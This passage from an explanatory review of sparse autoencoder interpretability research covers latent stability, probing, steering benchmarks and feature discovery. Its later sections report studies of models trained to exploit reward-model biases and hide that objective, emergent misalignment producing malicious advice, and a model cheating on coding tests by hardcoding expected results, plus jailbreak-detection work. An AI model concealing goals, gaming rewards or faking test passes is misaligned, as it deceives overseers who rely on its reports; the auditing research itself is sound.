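Researchers can test the theory's predictions without knowing the atoms. Peng and colleagues trained TopK dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. They raised the number of active latents from 32 to 128 as the dictionaries grew. Of the directions in the 4,096-latent dictionaries, 73% for one model and 69% for the other had a match in every larger dictionary, again with a similarity threshold of 0.7. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59%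 of their directions. For PCA, the shared percentage was mostly about 1% and never more than 15%.

The theory also predicts that general latents lost to splitting return in large enough dictionaries. The next table shows this for words beginning with "a" in dictionaries for the Gemini embedding model. It gives the share of words with each two-letter beginning that activate the general "a" latent.

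| Width | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

At width 2,048, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" were active on most of those words in place of the general "a" latent, as in absorption. Their directions were mixtures, which Peng and colleagues call molecules. The "ab" latent's direction, for example, was roughly 0.85 times the "ab" direction from the largest dictionary plus 0.36 times the "a" direction from the same dictionary. At width 131,072, the general and specific latents were active together.

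The dip disappeared when the researchers gave the smaller dictionaries as many active latents as the largest ones. This fits the results on wrong L0, and it may explain why the absorption study found the opposite trend with width. In that study's artificial example, the autoencoder reduced its L1 penalty by using one latent instead of two. Turning off the general latent has no such benefit when the number of active latents is fixed and sufficient.

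Molecules could also explain the Einstein latent. Leask and colleagues kept L0 between about 42 and 44 for all but their two smallest GPT-2 dictionaries, so the larger ones may have had too few active latents to represent Einstein's attributes separately. Nobody has repeated their experiment with a higher L0.

Peng and colleagues also show that a curve can arise when ordinary features with separate directions are active in overlapping combinations. Small sets of latents in their dictionaries reproduced curved arrangements of dates and colours. Curved data is therefore compatible with such features, but doesn't show that they produce the curve.

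### How both sets of results can hold

The two sides count different latents. About 3,000 directions in a 4,096-latent dictionary are persistent, and that number is only about 2% of a 131,072-latent dictionary. Paulo and Belrose compared entire dictionaries of equal width, so rare latents counted as much as common ones. The recovery principle gives no guarantee for rare latents. Common latents could therefore recur at every width while most of a large dictionary varied with the seed.

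How often a latent is active only partly explains whether it is stable. Gerasimov and colleagues found that stable latents were active on 0.44% of tokens on average, compared with 0.18% for unstable ones. But Paulo and Belrose found many latents that didn't recur even though they were active more often than the shared ones.

The studies also used different models. Peng and colleagues studied embeddings of whole texts, while the evidence on seeds and absorption comes from single-token activations inside language models. Peng and colleagues suggest testing the residual stream next.

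Recurrence across training runs is also limited evidence that a latent corresponds to a real unit, because distorted latents can recur too. If merging two correlated features lowers the loss, training tends to merge them in every run. Autoencoders with an L1 penalty are among the most stable across runs, yet they show absorption, which is also a distortion.

Whether an autoencoder recovers the true features can also depend on how researchers scale the activations. *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (Xiao and Wilson, 2026) examines the readout, the final matrix that turns activations into output scores and amplifies some directions more than others. Xiao and Wilson trained autoencoders on artificial data either before or after this scaling. The two versions contained the same information, but when the largest amplification was 100 times the smallest, the autoencoders recovered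 features much better in the coordinates where the features had been generated. For features generated before scaling, the average similarity between learned and true directions was 0.84 in the unscaled coordinates and 0.50 in the scaled ones. For features generated after scaling, it was 0.48 in the unscaled coordinates and 0.84 in the scaled ones. Runs that all used the wrong coordinates might therefore learn similar features and still miss the true ones.

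A direction can recur without the model using it. Testing whether the model uses a direction requires an intervention. In the "short" example, removing one component of one latent's direction removed that latent's effect on spelling. The experiments on dictionary width and embedding models compare directions and activity but include no interventions.

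## Do learned features beat simpler methods at detecting or controlling a known concept?

Researchers who know which concept they want can find a direction for it without a dictionary, by learning it from texts labeled as containing the concept or not. They detect the concept by measuring how far an activation points along that direction, and control it by adding the direction to the activation. For these tasks, a dictionary is worth training only if its latents work better or make the result easier to understand.

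### Probes on latents and on raw activations

The standard detector is a linear probe, which computes a score w·h + b from an activation h and learns w and b from labelled examples. In a large model, w has thousands of entries, so a probe trained on little data can fit accidental patterns. A probe on 16 SAE latents has only 16 weights. If one of those latents matches the concept, the probe should need fewer examples and work better on unfamiliar text.

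*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested detection on 113 yes-or-no classification datasets, the collection behind the sae-probes benchmark. The tasks included recognising front-page headlines, ungrammatical sentences and text written by ChatGPT. The researchers took the activation at the last token of each text from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, encoded it with Gemma Scope dictionaries, and trained sparse probes on 16 or 128 latents, as in SAEBench. They compared these probes with five ordinary methods applied directly to the activations, including logistic regression, nearest neighbours and a small neural network.

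The comparison simulates the choice a practitioner would face. For each dataset, the researchers chose the method with the best validation score and recorded its score on separate test data. They did this once with latent probes among the options and once without. With up to 1,024 training examples, they chose a latent probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and including latent probes slightly lowered the average test score.

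Latents might still help when the data are poor, so the group made the task harder in four ways:

- **Scarce data:** as few as two training examples.
- **Imbalance:** one class makes up as little as 5% of the data.
- **Wrong labels:** up to half of the training labels are corrupted.
- **Shifted test data:** in eight datasets, the test texts differ from the training texts, for example because they are in another language.

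Latent probes did not meaningfully improve average performance under the first three conditions, and they often did worse than logistic regression on shifted data. One latent identified English sentences containing "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 (0.5 is chance). Its AUC was only 0.64 on French translations because it doesn't respond to the French phrase.

An earlier result had favoured latents. In October 2024, Trenton Bricken and others at Anthropic reported that latent probes slightly outperformed activation probes on one dataset. They had summarised each text by the maximum value of each latent over all tokens, and had done the same with each coordinate of the activation. That is a weak baseline, because single coordinates of an activation have no particular meaning. When Kantamneni and colleagues took maximum latent values over all tokens, the share of datasets on which latent probes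 beat last-token baselines rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. They then built a baseline that could also use every token:

score = a₁(v·h₁) + a₂(v·h₂) + …,

where hₜ is the activation at token t. The weights aₜ are positive and sum to 1, and they depend on the dot product of hₜ with a second learned vector, so the probe learns which tokens to attend to. With this baseline available, latent probes won on only 8.7% of datasets. In a post about the project, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the researchers describe this as a repeated pattern in which promising results for latents disappeared once they had found a strong baseline.

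The group chose layer 20 because the ordinary methods worked best there, which may have slightly favoured those methods. The group also notes that even a dictionary of the model's true features might give only a mild advantage in probing. Better autoencoders may not change the result much. Among eight designs tested on Gemma 2 2B, newer ones did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant.

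### Detecting harmful requests

Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a more detailed test on one safety task in their March 2025 research update. The task was to detect prompts in which the user intends harm. Some prompts contained jailbreaks, which are wordings designed to make a model comply with requests it should refuse. Others looked harmful but were innocuous, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous instruction. The researchers trained on 4,046 prompts and tested on 3,850 from other sources, with jailbreaks and disguises absent from training.

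An ordinary linear probe generalised better than probes on a few latents, which had been expected to do better by ignoring superficial cues. The linear probe had an AUC of 1.0 on familiar kinds of prompts and above 0.999 on new ones. No single latent could separate even the training examples well. Probes on about 20 latents worked on familiar kinds of prompts but did distinctly worse on new ones. Fine-tuning the dictionary on chat data closed only about half the gap between the latent probes and the linear probe.

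One cause is that the dictionary loses relevant information. A linear probe trained on the reconstruction instead of the original activation had an AUC only 0.002 lower on familiar prompts but 0.048 lower on new ones. Smith and colleagues consider several other explanations. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or the dictionary may contain distorted versions of the right ones. Superficial cues may also have latents of their own, in which case limiting a probe to a few latents would not favor the real signal over those cues.

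The comparison somewhat understates what latents contributed, because they also helped reveal flaws in the data. In an early version, only the harmless prompts contained questions, so a latent that responded to question marks was one of the best at separating the data. The researchers corrected such differences before the final comparison, which helped the linear probe too.

After these results and similar ones from other groups, the team lowered the priority of fundamental research on sparse autoencoders. It speculated that the field had invested too much in them, though it still expected them to be useful for investigating unexplained behaviour. It turned to comparing models and to studying reasoning models and models deliberately trained to deceive. Google DeepMind nevertheless released Gemma Scope 2 later that year.

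### Classifiers that do work

Other studies have reached more favourable conclusions. Gallifant and colleagues reported in 2025 that classifiers built on Gemma latents beat classifiers built on raw activations for safety-related datasets. They combined latents from all tokens, whereas their baseline used only the last token. Lamsiyah and colleagues caution that this difference may not fully explain the result, because Kantamneni and colleagues also combined latents across tokens. Finding the cause would require repeating both studies with the same model, data, latents and classifier. The two studies do show that the choice of baseline can determine which method performs better.

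*Qwen-Scope* describes a classifier for toxic text that needs no training beyond the autoencoder. The Qwen Team took 4,000 labelled examples in each of 13 languages and calculated, for every latent,

Δ = share of toxic texts that activate it − share of clean texts that activate it.

The classifier uses at most ten latents, those with the highest Δ, and labels a text toxic if any of them is active on any token. On 1,000 other English texts, it reached an F1 score above 0.90 with both Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B. With a tenth of the labelled data, it reached 99% of its performance with all the data, averaged over languages. Latents chosen on English text also worked well in Russian and French, but much less well in Arabic, Chinese and Amharic.

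A user can trace each decision to a particular latent and token, which is hard to do with an ordinary probe. But the Qwen Team reports no comparison with a linear probe trained on the same examples, so the result doesn't show that latents detect toxicity better than a probe, or even as well.

### How to edit an activation

To steer a model, researchers change its activations while it runs. The simplest edit adds a direction:

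h′ = h + αd,

where d can be a latent's decoder direction or any other vector, and α sets the strength. A negative α suppresses the concept. *Qwen-Scope* gives an example in which a model answered an English prompt partly in Chinese. A latent for Chinese was highly active, and suppressing it removed the Chinese text.

Researchers can also set a latent to a chosen value. The autoencoder splits the activation into a reconstruction and an error, h = b + Dz + e, where D is the decoder matrix and b its offset. If z′ contains the edited latent values, then keeping the error gives

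h′ = b + Dz′ + e = h + D(z′ − z).

Changing one latent from 2 to 5 therefore adds three times its decoder direction and leaves everything else in the activation alone.

The alternative is to pass on the edited reconstruction b + Dz′ without the error e. Dropping e changes the activation by −e even when nothing is edited (z′ = z), and this can make the model much worse at predicting text, as it did for Pythia-70M in the first section. A researcher might mistake this damage for an effect of editing the latent.

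Keeping the error solves this problem, but a large α can still produce an activation unlike any the model normally computes. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend comparing an edit with others of the same size, using values that occur naturally, and checking for effects on unrelated behaviour.

### AxBench

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared latents with simpler methods for detecting and steering concepts. They sampled 500 concepts from Neuronpedia's labels for Gemma Scope latents, so each concept came with a latent that supposedly represented it. They used a language model to generate 144 training examples per concept for the methods that need labelled data.

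The steering test used each method to push two Gemma 2 chat models toward a concept while they answered general instructions. A judge model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction, and fluency. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 3/(½ + ½ + 1) = 1.5, and a single rating of 0 makes the score 0. The researchers tuned the steering strength for each concept on separate instructions.

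The table gives averages over two layers in each model. Difference in means is the average activation on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training a small set of added weights. ReFT-r1, the researchers' own method, learns a single direction for both tasks.

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
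| LoRA fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Latent chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Latent chosen with the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

Bad latent labels explain much of the poor detection result. Choosing the latent that best separated the training examples, instead of choosing one by its label, raised the AUC from 0.695 to 0.917. But a classifier that only counts words did about as well.

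The linear probe was among the best methods for detecting a concept but one of the worst for steering. A probe is trained only to tell two sets of texts apart, and some of its weights may just cancel out noise, so adding them to an activation does not necessarily make the model write about the concept. A latent's effect can also differ from what it detects, as with the business competition latent described earlier.

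Prompting has an unusual advantage here because chat models learn to follow instructions. Comparing the latents with difference in means is fairer because both methods add a single direction, but the latents did worse there too.

### Choosing latents by their effect

Dana Arad and colleagues argued in 2025 that latents steer well when researchers pick the right ones. To help pick them, they proposed an output score that estimates a latent's effect on what the model writes.

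Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, used this score as part of a new selection method. They ran posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums through Gemma 2 9B and matched latents to the tags users had given the posts, such as "baseball". A latent matches a tag if it is active on a large share of the tokens in posts with that tag and on few tokens elsewhere. They then removed rare tags, filtered out latents with low output scores, and kept the 50 best tag-latent pairs for each forum. They tuned the steering strength separately for each pair.

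On several forums, the selected latents scored about as well as LoRA had in *AxBench*, but still below prompting. The output score accounted for only a modest part of the gain. Latents selected without it also steered better than random ones, even with Neuronpedia's labels for both. Very sparse dictionaries worked about as well as less sparse ones.

The comparison with LoRA is weaker than it looks. Jørgensen and Hansen took the LoRA score from *AxBench*, which used different concepts, and did not run LoRA on their own tags. Their tags seem easier, because prompting also scored higher on them. They also kept only the best-matching latents, while *AxBench* sampled concepts from all the labels. The study shows that some latents are good for steering and that researchers can find them with labelled data. It did not test whether these latents beat a direction computed from the same labelled data.

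Steering with latents can also have side effects. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* reports that amplifying refusal latents made a model more resistant to jailbreaks but lowered its performance on several benchmarks, even for safe prompts. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as controlled damage and consider it more useful in research than in products.

Sparse autoencoders have had a few clearer successes. Kantamneni and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which setting latents to zero was more effective than the baselines at stopping a model from writing regular expressions (patterns for searching text) when labelled data were scarce. Smith and colleagues regard such cases as somewhat niche, because the concepts are simple and a dictionary is likely to capture them. Eoin Farrell and colleagues found latents less effective than other methods on a harder task, removing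 knowledge about biological weapons.

### Making a model answer in another language

*CLaS-Bench* (2026) tests whether steering can make a model answer in a chosen language. It has 70 questions in 32 languages, and any of the 32 can be the target language for each question. The score, from 0 to 100, is the harmonic mean of the share of answers in the target language and the answers' relevance to the question.

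For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, difference in means averaged 84.5 on the residual stream and 42.3 on latents. Editing language-selective neurons scored 80.1, and an English instruction to answer in the target language scored 67.7. In Swahili, however, the instruction scored 83.8, compared with 49.8 for difference in means on the residual stream.

The arithmetic of the two difference methods shows why latents are at a disadvantage here. Write h̄, z̄ and ē for the average activation, latent values and error on text in a given language. Since h = b + Dz + e, the difference between a target and a source language is

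h̄_target − h̄_source = D(z̄_target − z̄_source) + (ē_target − ē_source).

The left side is the plain direction, and the first term on the right is the latent direction. At the same layer, the latent direction is therefore the plain direction without any language information the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. Averaging over many latents also loses their main advantage, that each one can stand for something specific.

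This may not account for the whole gap. As Lamsiyah and colleagues point out, the best plain direction came from layer 20 and the best latent direction from layer 25, and autoencoders were available for only some layers. The plain method did better as tested, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using latents. The gap was also much larger for Japanese (84.6 for the plain direction and 10.0 for latents) than for Chinese (97.6 and 85.4).

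### Latents as a training signal

Steering requires an edit at every token, so the Qwen Team also used latents to change the model itself. One target was unwanted language mixing, in which a model slips into another language partway through an answer. The team found that the pre-activation of a Chinese latent tends to rise over the tokens before a switch to Chinese. Their fine-tuning method therefore adds a penalty to the usual loss for predicting text:

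L = L_text + λ × average of [ReLU(π₁ − α₁) + ReLU(π₂ − α₂) + …].

Here π₁, π₂ and so on are the pre-activations of the unwanted language's latents, and each α is a typical value for the corresponding latent on text in the language being written. The penalty applies only when a pre-activation exceeds its α.

The table shows the percentage of answers that contained the unwanted language after training on 210,000 examples. GRPO is a reinforcement learning method.

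| Method | Qwen3-1.7B, Chinese | Qwen3-1.7B, Korean | Qwen3-8B, Chinese | Qwen3-8B, Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.81 | 0.36 | 0.96 | 0.43 |
| Fine-tuning and GRPO | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.70 | 0.22 |
| Penalty baseline | 0.53 | 0.06 | 0.70 | 0.23 |
| Latent penalty | 0.22 | 0.00 | 0.66 | 0.07 |

The latent penalty did best in 11 of the 12 Qwen3 comparisons, which also covered Russian and a smaller training set. Its advantage was small for Chinese in the larger model. Some scores on general benchmarks rose and others fell, all by less than three percentage points. The team doesn't report results for the same penalty using a plain activation direction for each language instead of latents, so the latents may not be essential.

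A second target was endless repetition, in which a model gets stuck in a loop. Penalising the latents linked to repetition could do harm, because they are also active when a model repeats something for a good reason, such as restating answer choices. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to each question and learns from their rewards, but endless repetition is rare, so the model seldom gets a chance to learn to avoid it. Instead of penalising the repetition latents, the team switched them on while generating one answer in each group, to give the model a bad example to learn from.

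In three Qwen3 models, this quickly reduced repetition to a very low level, while ordinary reinforcement learning reduced it only modestly. On a multilingual mathematics test, the largest model's score rose from 76.6% to 82.4%, compared with 77.6% after ordinary reinforcement learning. On an instruction-following test, Qwen3-8B's score fell from 71.0% to 69.0%, compared with 70.4% after ordinary reinforcement learning, which was the only baseline. A program could also produce repetitive answers by copying text, but the team doesn't report trying that.

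The team had first tried using steering to generate good answers. This failed because steering could not produce correct multi-step reasoning and sometimes made the text less fluent. Poor fluency matters less when the text is an example the model learns to avoid.

The team also used latents to choose safety training data. They looked for safety-related latents that the existing data did not activate and had language models write examples to activate them. Trained on 4,000 real examples and 4,000 of these synthetic ones, Qwen3-8B handled 77.8% of test prompts correctly, compared with 72.0% when the 4,000 synthetic examples covered safety topics without targeting latents. The whole gain came from fewer refusals of harmless requests, which fell from 36.0% to 20.5%, while successful attacks rose from 20.0% to 24.0%.

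### A successful edit may not reveal the mechanism

A latent can predict a behaviour without having much influence on it. Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, looked for latents that predict when Gemma 3 models will answer multiple-choice questions wrongly. They filtered out latents that mainly tracked the answer letter, the prompt format or the topic, then edited the rest. These edits changed the models' preferences among the answers more than edits to random active latents did, but rarely turned a wrong answer into a right one. The direction of the effect was also not stable when the researchers reordered the answers or changed the prompt format.

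Even when an edit reliably changes the answer, it may work through a route that the model doesn't normally use. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a counterexample by Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues from 2024, which a toy model with three-number activations can illustrate. Suppose the activation is (1, 0, 1) when a sentence is about a man and (−1, 0, −1) when it is about a woman, and the model computes its output as

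2 × second number + third number.

The output is 1 for a man and −1 for a woman, and all the information comes from the third number. The first number also tracks gender but doesn't affect the output. The second would affect the output if it changed, but it is always zero on real text.

The direction (1, 1, 0) doesn't involve the third number. A researcher runs the sentence about a man and replaces the activation's component along this direction with the component from the sentence about a woman. This subtracts (1, 1, 0) and gives (0, −1, 1). The output is now 2 × (−1) + 1 = −1, the same as for a woman.

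The edit moved a signal from a number that doesn't affect the model's answer into one that is normally inactive. The third number, which the model uses to answer, still has its value for a man. So the edit doesn't prove that the model stores gender along (1, 1, 0) and uses it to answer, although it appears to. Keeping the reconstruction error doesn't prevent this misleading result, because the problem is the direction of the edit.

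Researchers can also wrongly conclude that a model doesn't use a latent. If the model computes the same thing in two ways, removing a latent it uses may change nothing because the other route compensates. To identify the mechanism, researchers also have to check that the parts the edit affects vary on normal text, and that later steps respond to them as the explanation predicts.

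## Can learned features reveal things nobody was looking for?

The tests in the previous section started with a concept chosen in advance, such as toxicity or harmful intent. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that such tests miss what dictionaries are best at. Detection and steering take a concept as input, while discovery produces concepts as output. For example, a researcher might ask which headlines attract readers and want a list of concepts that answers the question. The paper calls a concept unknown if the researcher could not have named it in advance, even if the idea itself is familiar. A researcher who knows what surprise is may still not know that it predicts clicks.

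A probe needs labelled examples, so it can't find a concept that nobody has thought of. A dictionary already contains candidate concepts, and the researcher only has to pick out the relevant ones. A latent's mistakes also matter less when it is used to find hypotheses than when it is used as a detector. A latent that misses half the headlines about protests makes a poor detector, but a researcher can still use it to arrive at protests as a hypothesis, then have a language model label every headline for that concept and stop using the latent.

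One of their main examples comes from the work on Claude 3.5 Haiku described earlier. The model wrote a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it" and second in "rabbit". Latents for "rabbit" and for words that rhyme with "it" were active before the model began the second line. This suggests that it had planned the rhyme, and interventions supported that interpretation. A probe trained to predict the last word of the next line might also have detected the planning, but someone would have had to suspect the planning before training the probe.

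Peng and colleagues accept that some researchers consider known concepts more important, and that dictionaries may be useful for those too. Their distinction explains why the negative results don't rule out discovery, but it doesn't show that dictionaries explore better than simpler methods, such as searching the training data or asking a language model for hypotheses. Whether they do depends on the individual cases.

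### What researchers found in Claude 3 Sonnet

Early dictionaries were trained on activations from small models, and it was unclear whether the method would work on large ones. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized production model. They trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the residual stream halfway through the model. Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance.

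Templeton and colleagues found latents for the Golden Gate Bridge, brain science and errors in code. Many responded to the same concept in several languages, and some responded to images, although the dictionaries were trained only on text. One latent for transport infrastructure was active on trains, ferries, tunnels and even wormholes. To check four of the simpler interpretations, they had Claude 3 Opus rate about 1,000 activations of each latent from 0 to 3 for how well the text fitted the interpretation. The text fitted well where activations were strong. The bridge latent also activated more weakly on other bridges and tourist attractions.

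Switching latents on changed the model's output in ways that matched their labels. Holding the bridge latent at a high value made the model keep bringing the Golden Gate Bridge into its answers. The group also found latents for deception, power-seeking, sycophancy and dangerous content, and showed that manipulating them affected what the model wrote.

Nobody had to specify these concepts in advance, so the study supports the idea that a dictionary can list what a large model represents. It is weaker evidence that a dictionary can uncover a problem. Any model that can discuss lying probably represents lying, and Templeton and colleagues distinguish between knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying. Making a model talk about a bridge doesn't require a dictionary, since a prompt can do it.

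### Tracing misbehaviour to a persona

In 2025, Jan Betley and others reported that GPT-4o became broadly malicious after fine-tuning on code with security flaws, an effect called emergent misalignment. In the OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced the same effect by training models on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank.

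The misbehaviour was known but its cause was not. To look for the cause, they compared the model before and after fine-tuning:

1. They trained a dictionary of 2.1 million latents on GPT-4o's middle layer, using text from its pretraining data.
2. They ran 44 prompts through both versions of the model and calculated how much each latent's average activation had changed.
3. They took the 1,000 latents with the largest increases and steered the original model with each one.
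4. They kept the ten that caused the most misalignment while leaving no more than 10% of answers incoherent. They then checked that suppressing these latents made the fine-tuned models behave better.

The strongest of the ten latents, which Wang and colleagues called the "toxic persona" latent, was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters and on jailbreaks that ask a model to play a role. Several of the others concerned sarcasm. In their main comparison, the change in the toxic persona latent separated all the misaligned models from the aligned ones. They suggest that a model learns to imitate many characters during pretraining, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the characters likely to give such advice, along with the rest of those characters' behaviour.

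Some support for this explanation came from models' written reasoning rather than from the dictionary. When the group trained reasoning models to give bad answers, the models sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona" in that reasoning. Someone reading it could have formed the same hypothesis, but would not have gotten a direction to steer with, and GPT-4o doesn't write such reasoning.

The latent was also useful as a warning sign. Its activation rose when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. The latent was more active, too, in a model trained to cheat on coding problems. That model scored zero on the main misalignment test but showed more deception in other tests.

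Wang and colleagues say they made faster progress with the dictionary than with simpler ways of finding directions, but they did not measure this. One simpler method is to subtract the original model's average activation from the fine-tuned model's, which gives a single unlabelled direction. *Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models*, a partial replication, does this for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then uses a dictionary to break the direction into parts that a person can name. It reports similar latents, including some for villains and gaslighting.

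Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this was an easy case, because they already had a test for the misbehaviour and the fine-tuning was brief. They also ranked latents by their change on the fine-tuning data alone, without the 44 prompts, and the toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents still came in the top 100. But someone who didn't know about the misbehaviour would have had to recognise these latents by their labels, because the steering test requires a behaviour to measure.

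Prior expectations can also limit what researchers find. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) starts with the 200 latents whose activity rose most in each domain and the 200 whose activity fell most. The researchers then choose among these by hand, giving priority to latents with labels such as jailbreaks, toxic content and sarcasm, partly because earlier studies had pointed to them. This saves work but makes an unfamiliar cause easier to miss.

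### Looking for causes instead of changes

The latents that change most during fine-tuning are not necessarily the ones that cause the misbehaviour. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, therefore ranked latents by their estimated effect on particular answers. For a latent with decoder direction d, the estimate at each token of the prompt is

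δ = −(g · d)((a − ā) · d),

where a is the activation, ā is the average activation over many prompts, and g is the gradient of the model's loss on the answer. The loss is high when the model considers the answer unlikely. If g · d is −0.2 and the activation's component along d is 3 above average, δ is 0.6. Setting that component to its average would therefore raise the loss by about 0.6. They averaged δ over the prompt, then took the difference between a bad answer and a good answer to the same prompt. The ranking needs only one model, provided it gives both kinds of answer.

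They tried this on a model with emergent misalignment and on another that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't. In both cases, more latents affected the behaviour under steering among the 100 highest-ranked than among the 100 whose activations changed most.

The same latent came first in both rankings. It responds to heated political argument and promotes words such as "outrage" and "screaming". Steering with it increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable endorsement by 40%. Nobody was looking for a link between the two behaviours, so this is a better example of discovery than the search for the persona latents. Steering shows that the latent can produce both behaviours, and the approximate attribution scores are evidence that it also contributes to them without steering.

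Latents that become less active can matter too. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* describes the latent whose activity fell most in misaligned models compared with controls. It responds to instructional and explanatory web pages with a tone like ChatGPT's, so a search for latents related to evil would have missed it. Steering with this latent reduced misalignment to below 1% in all the misaligned models, with less than 1% of answers incoherent.

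All these comparisons use one dictionary for both models or both kinds of answer. Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking vs. NoThinking*, instead trained one dictionary on a reasoning model's activations when it reasons in writing and another on its activations when it answers directly. They report that a few latents were intensely active when the model reasoned in writing, while activity was spread more evenly when it answered directly. But the dictionaries were also trained with different batch sizes and amounts of data, which may explain some of the contrast.

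### Auditing a model with a hidden objective

An auditor may not know whether there is anything to find. In 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues staged such a search at Anthropic, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents about reward models, which score answers during training. The documents described 52 biases in these reward models, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught Haiku to exploit 47 of the biases and to conceal why. It also exploited the other five, which suggests that it had learned a general objective of pleasing reward models.

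Four teams then investigated the model without knowing any of this.

| Team | Access | What led to the discovery | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights, training data, dictionaries | A latent for reward model biases | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights, training data, dictionaries | Latents, and answers begun by the auditor | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and training data, no dictionaries | Answers begun by the auditor, then keyword search | 10 |
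| 4 | Conversation with the model only | Not discovered | More than 70 |

One researcher on Team 1 gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors" and inspected the latents active on the full stop. After checking almost 200, the researcher found one that activated most strongly on text from the invented documents.

Marks and colleagues later found that an ordinary search would also have worked, which weakens this apparent success for dictionaries. They used a small embedding model to rank the training documents by similarity to the same sentence. One of the invented documents came 20th, although only 1 in 10,000 documents in the collection was invented. The search doesn't use the audited model, so Team 1's latent may simply have responded to text about the behaviour of AI systems. The hours each team took aren't clear evidence for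 dictionaries either, since the teams differed in size and experience, and Team 3 needed less time than Team 2.

The dictionary did better in some of the follow-up tests. Searches usually failed when the query was an example of the odd behaviour, such as an unsuitable recipe with chocolate, whereas latents for reward model biases were active on such examples. The researchers also found 83 latents that were active on the token marking the start of the assistant's turn in more than 90% of 100 ordinary conversations. Two of these latents concerned reward model biases, which suggests that the model connected the biases with its own role. But the researchers already knew the answer when they ran these tests, and the invented documents stated the secret outright. The latents might be much harder to interpret if no training text explained the objective. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game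 Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) provides a similar model for others to test.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared auditing tools on a larger scale in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and had an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigate each version 16 times with each tool. With conversation alone, the agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which used another language model to write varied passages for the audited model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model.

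They did help with one model, which was trained to be sceptical of AI regulation. The agent succeeded in 8 of 16 runs, up from 1, because active latents for regulation and criticism of government suggested what to ask about. But two of the prompting tools succeeded in 15 runs, and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations, succeeded in 14.

Part of the problem was how the agent used the evidence. One model cheated at programming by writing the expected test results into its code. Its active latents included one for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent asked only general questions about coding and missed the cheating. The tool also took its latents from 50 generic prompts, which may not trigger a behaviour that appears only in special circumstances. The results are therefore stronger evidence against this way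 of using dictionaries than against dictionaries in general. The hidden behaviours in both studies were planted, so neither shows how well the tools would find one that arose by accident.

### Finding patterns in collections of text

Dictionaries can also help researchers study text itself. HypotheSAEs, a method that Rajiv Movva and others introduced in 2025, is used to find concepts that predict an outcome, such as how much attention a headline gets or which party a congressional speech came from. As Peng and colleagues, who include Movva, describe it, researchers train a sparse autoencoder on embeddings of the texts, select latents that predict the outcome, and have a language model describe them. Each description becomes a hypothesis, such as "headlines about economic inequality get more engagement".

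Here the researchers did compare the dictionary with simpler methods: selecting coordinates of the embeddings directly, asking a language model for hypotheses, and using topic models or short word sequences. The dictionary produced more statistically significant hypotheses than these methods, and human raters judged them more helpful. This result is the most direct support for the argument about unknown concepts.

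Searching a large dictionary also produces coincidences. If none of 10,000 latents had any real connection to engagement, about 500 would still pass a test at the 5% level. Lamsiyah and colleagues consider a predictive claim moderately supported only if it holds on new data and the researchers compare it with a relevant baseline. Researchers can test the hypothesis without the latent by having a language model label new headlines for the proposed concept. Even if the concept predicts engagement in that test, it may not cause it.

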